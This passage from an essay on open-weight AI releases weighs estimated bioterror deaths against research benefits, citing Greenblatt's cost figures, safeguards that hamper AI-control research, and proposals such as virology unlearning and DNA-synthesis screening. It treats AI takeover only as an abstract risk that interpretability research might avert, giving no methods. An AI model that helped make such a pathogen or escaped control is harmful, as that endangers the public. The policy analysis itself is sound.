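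Outside researchers are losing some access to closed models, whereas an open-weight model stays available for as long as somebody keeps a copy. *Conditional misalignment* fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as well as DeepSeek's model. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company closed self-service fine-tuning to new organisations in May 2026, and existing customers can't start new jobs after 6 January 2027. The page also lists o3 for removal on 11 December 2026. After that, outsiders won't be able to repeat experiments on o3, such as Palisade's chess test, without a special arrangement.

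Safeguards can also hinder safety research and testing. In the discussion of *Model access for third parties*, a 2026 LessWrong post, one researcher reported that safeguards against hacking had recently been a huge problem for their team's work on AI control. OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards for testing, but Apollo Research, another independent evaluator, couldn't use Claude Fable without its restrictions on AI research. European guidelines call for giving evaluators versions with the fewest safeguards, but that helps people who test a model before release more than everyone else.

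This may improve, according to the same discussion. As models become more dangerous, companies will want to rely less on trusting their own employees, so they will need internal tools that are safe even in the wrong hands. Letting outsiders use those tools should then be much easier. Companies haven't done this widely so far, but if they did, most of the research case for publishing dangerous weights would disappear.

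### Objections to the trade

Many people would reject the comparison before looking at the numbers, because it accepts many deaths now for a speculative benefit later. The people who died in a pandemic would not have agreed to this, and most would never have heard of the research that supposedly justified it. This objection is partly why Greenblatt won't advocate the releases. But the misuse deaths aren't certain either. They are an average over many years with no extra deaths and a rare year with tens of millions, so both sides of the comparison are guesses about unlikely catastrophes. Still, it takes a much shorter chain of events for a terrorist to make a virus using a model than for an interpretability paper to prevent a takeover years later.

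Greenblatt himself doubts that the ordinary benefits of open weights would justify the deaths. He values a life at $1 million to $10 million, which puts the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To make up for that, publishing the weights would have to raise world output by roughly 0.1% to 1% compared with offering the same model as a closed service. So someone who thinks these releases are as likely to raise takeover risk as to lower it should oppose them, or at least want the misuse danger reduced first.

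Reducing the risk of misuse doesn't require settling the argument about takeover. Greenblatt guesses that removing virology from the training data, or making the model unlearn it, could cut the risk to a half or a third, although terrorists could try to teach the model virology again. Better checks on who orders synthetic DNA could remove most of the risk at this level of capability. Hardly any safety researcher needs a model that knows how to make viruses, so these precautions would save lives while barely hindering the research.

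Greenblatt also calls it "a unilateral and aggressive action" for a company to publish a model that has a reasonable chance of being this dangerous, unless an impartial and legitimate body, such as a well-informed citizens' assembly, has made the decision. A company that profits from the release is badly placed to judge whether its benefits justify strangers' deaths, which could happen in countries with no influence over the company. The mandatory tests that Amodei proposed in Anthropic's July statement could greatly improve estimates of how much a model helps terrorists, but they can't show whether publishing it makes takeover more or less likely, and Greenblatt's whole conclusion depends on that.

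Some people accept that today's releases may do more good than harm but would still oppose them, to set a precedent before more dangerous models arrive. Greenblatt isn't persuaded, because this means fighting hard for something one only half believes in, and the precedent might not hold. One reader thought some people should still say in advance that the releases are a terrible idea, so that others would trust them after a disaster. Alexander also opposes campaigning, but suggests in *Open Questions On Open Weights* that people worried about AI should state their honest predictions about open weights. He says most AI safety organisations have stayed quietly neutral.
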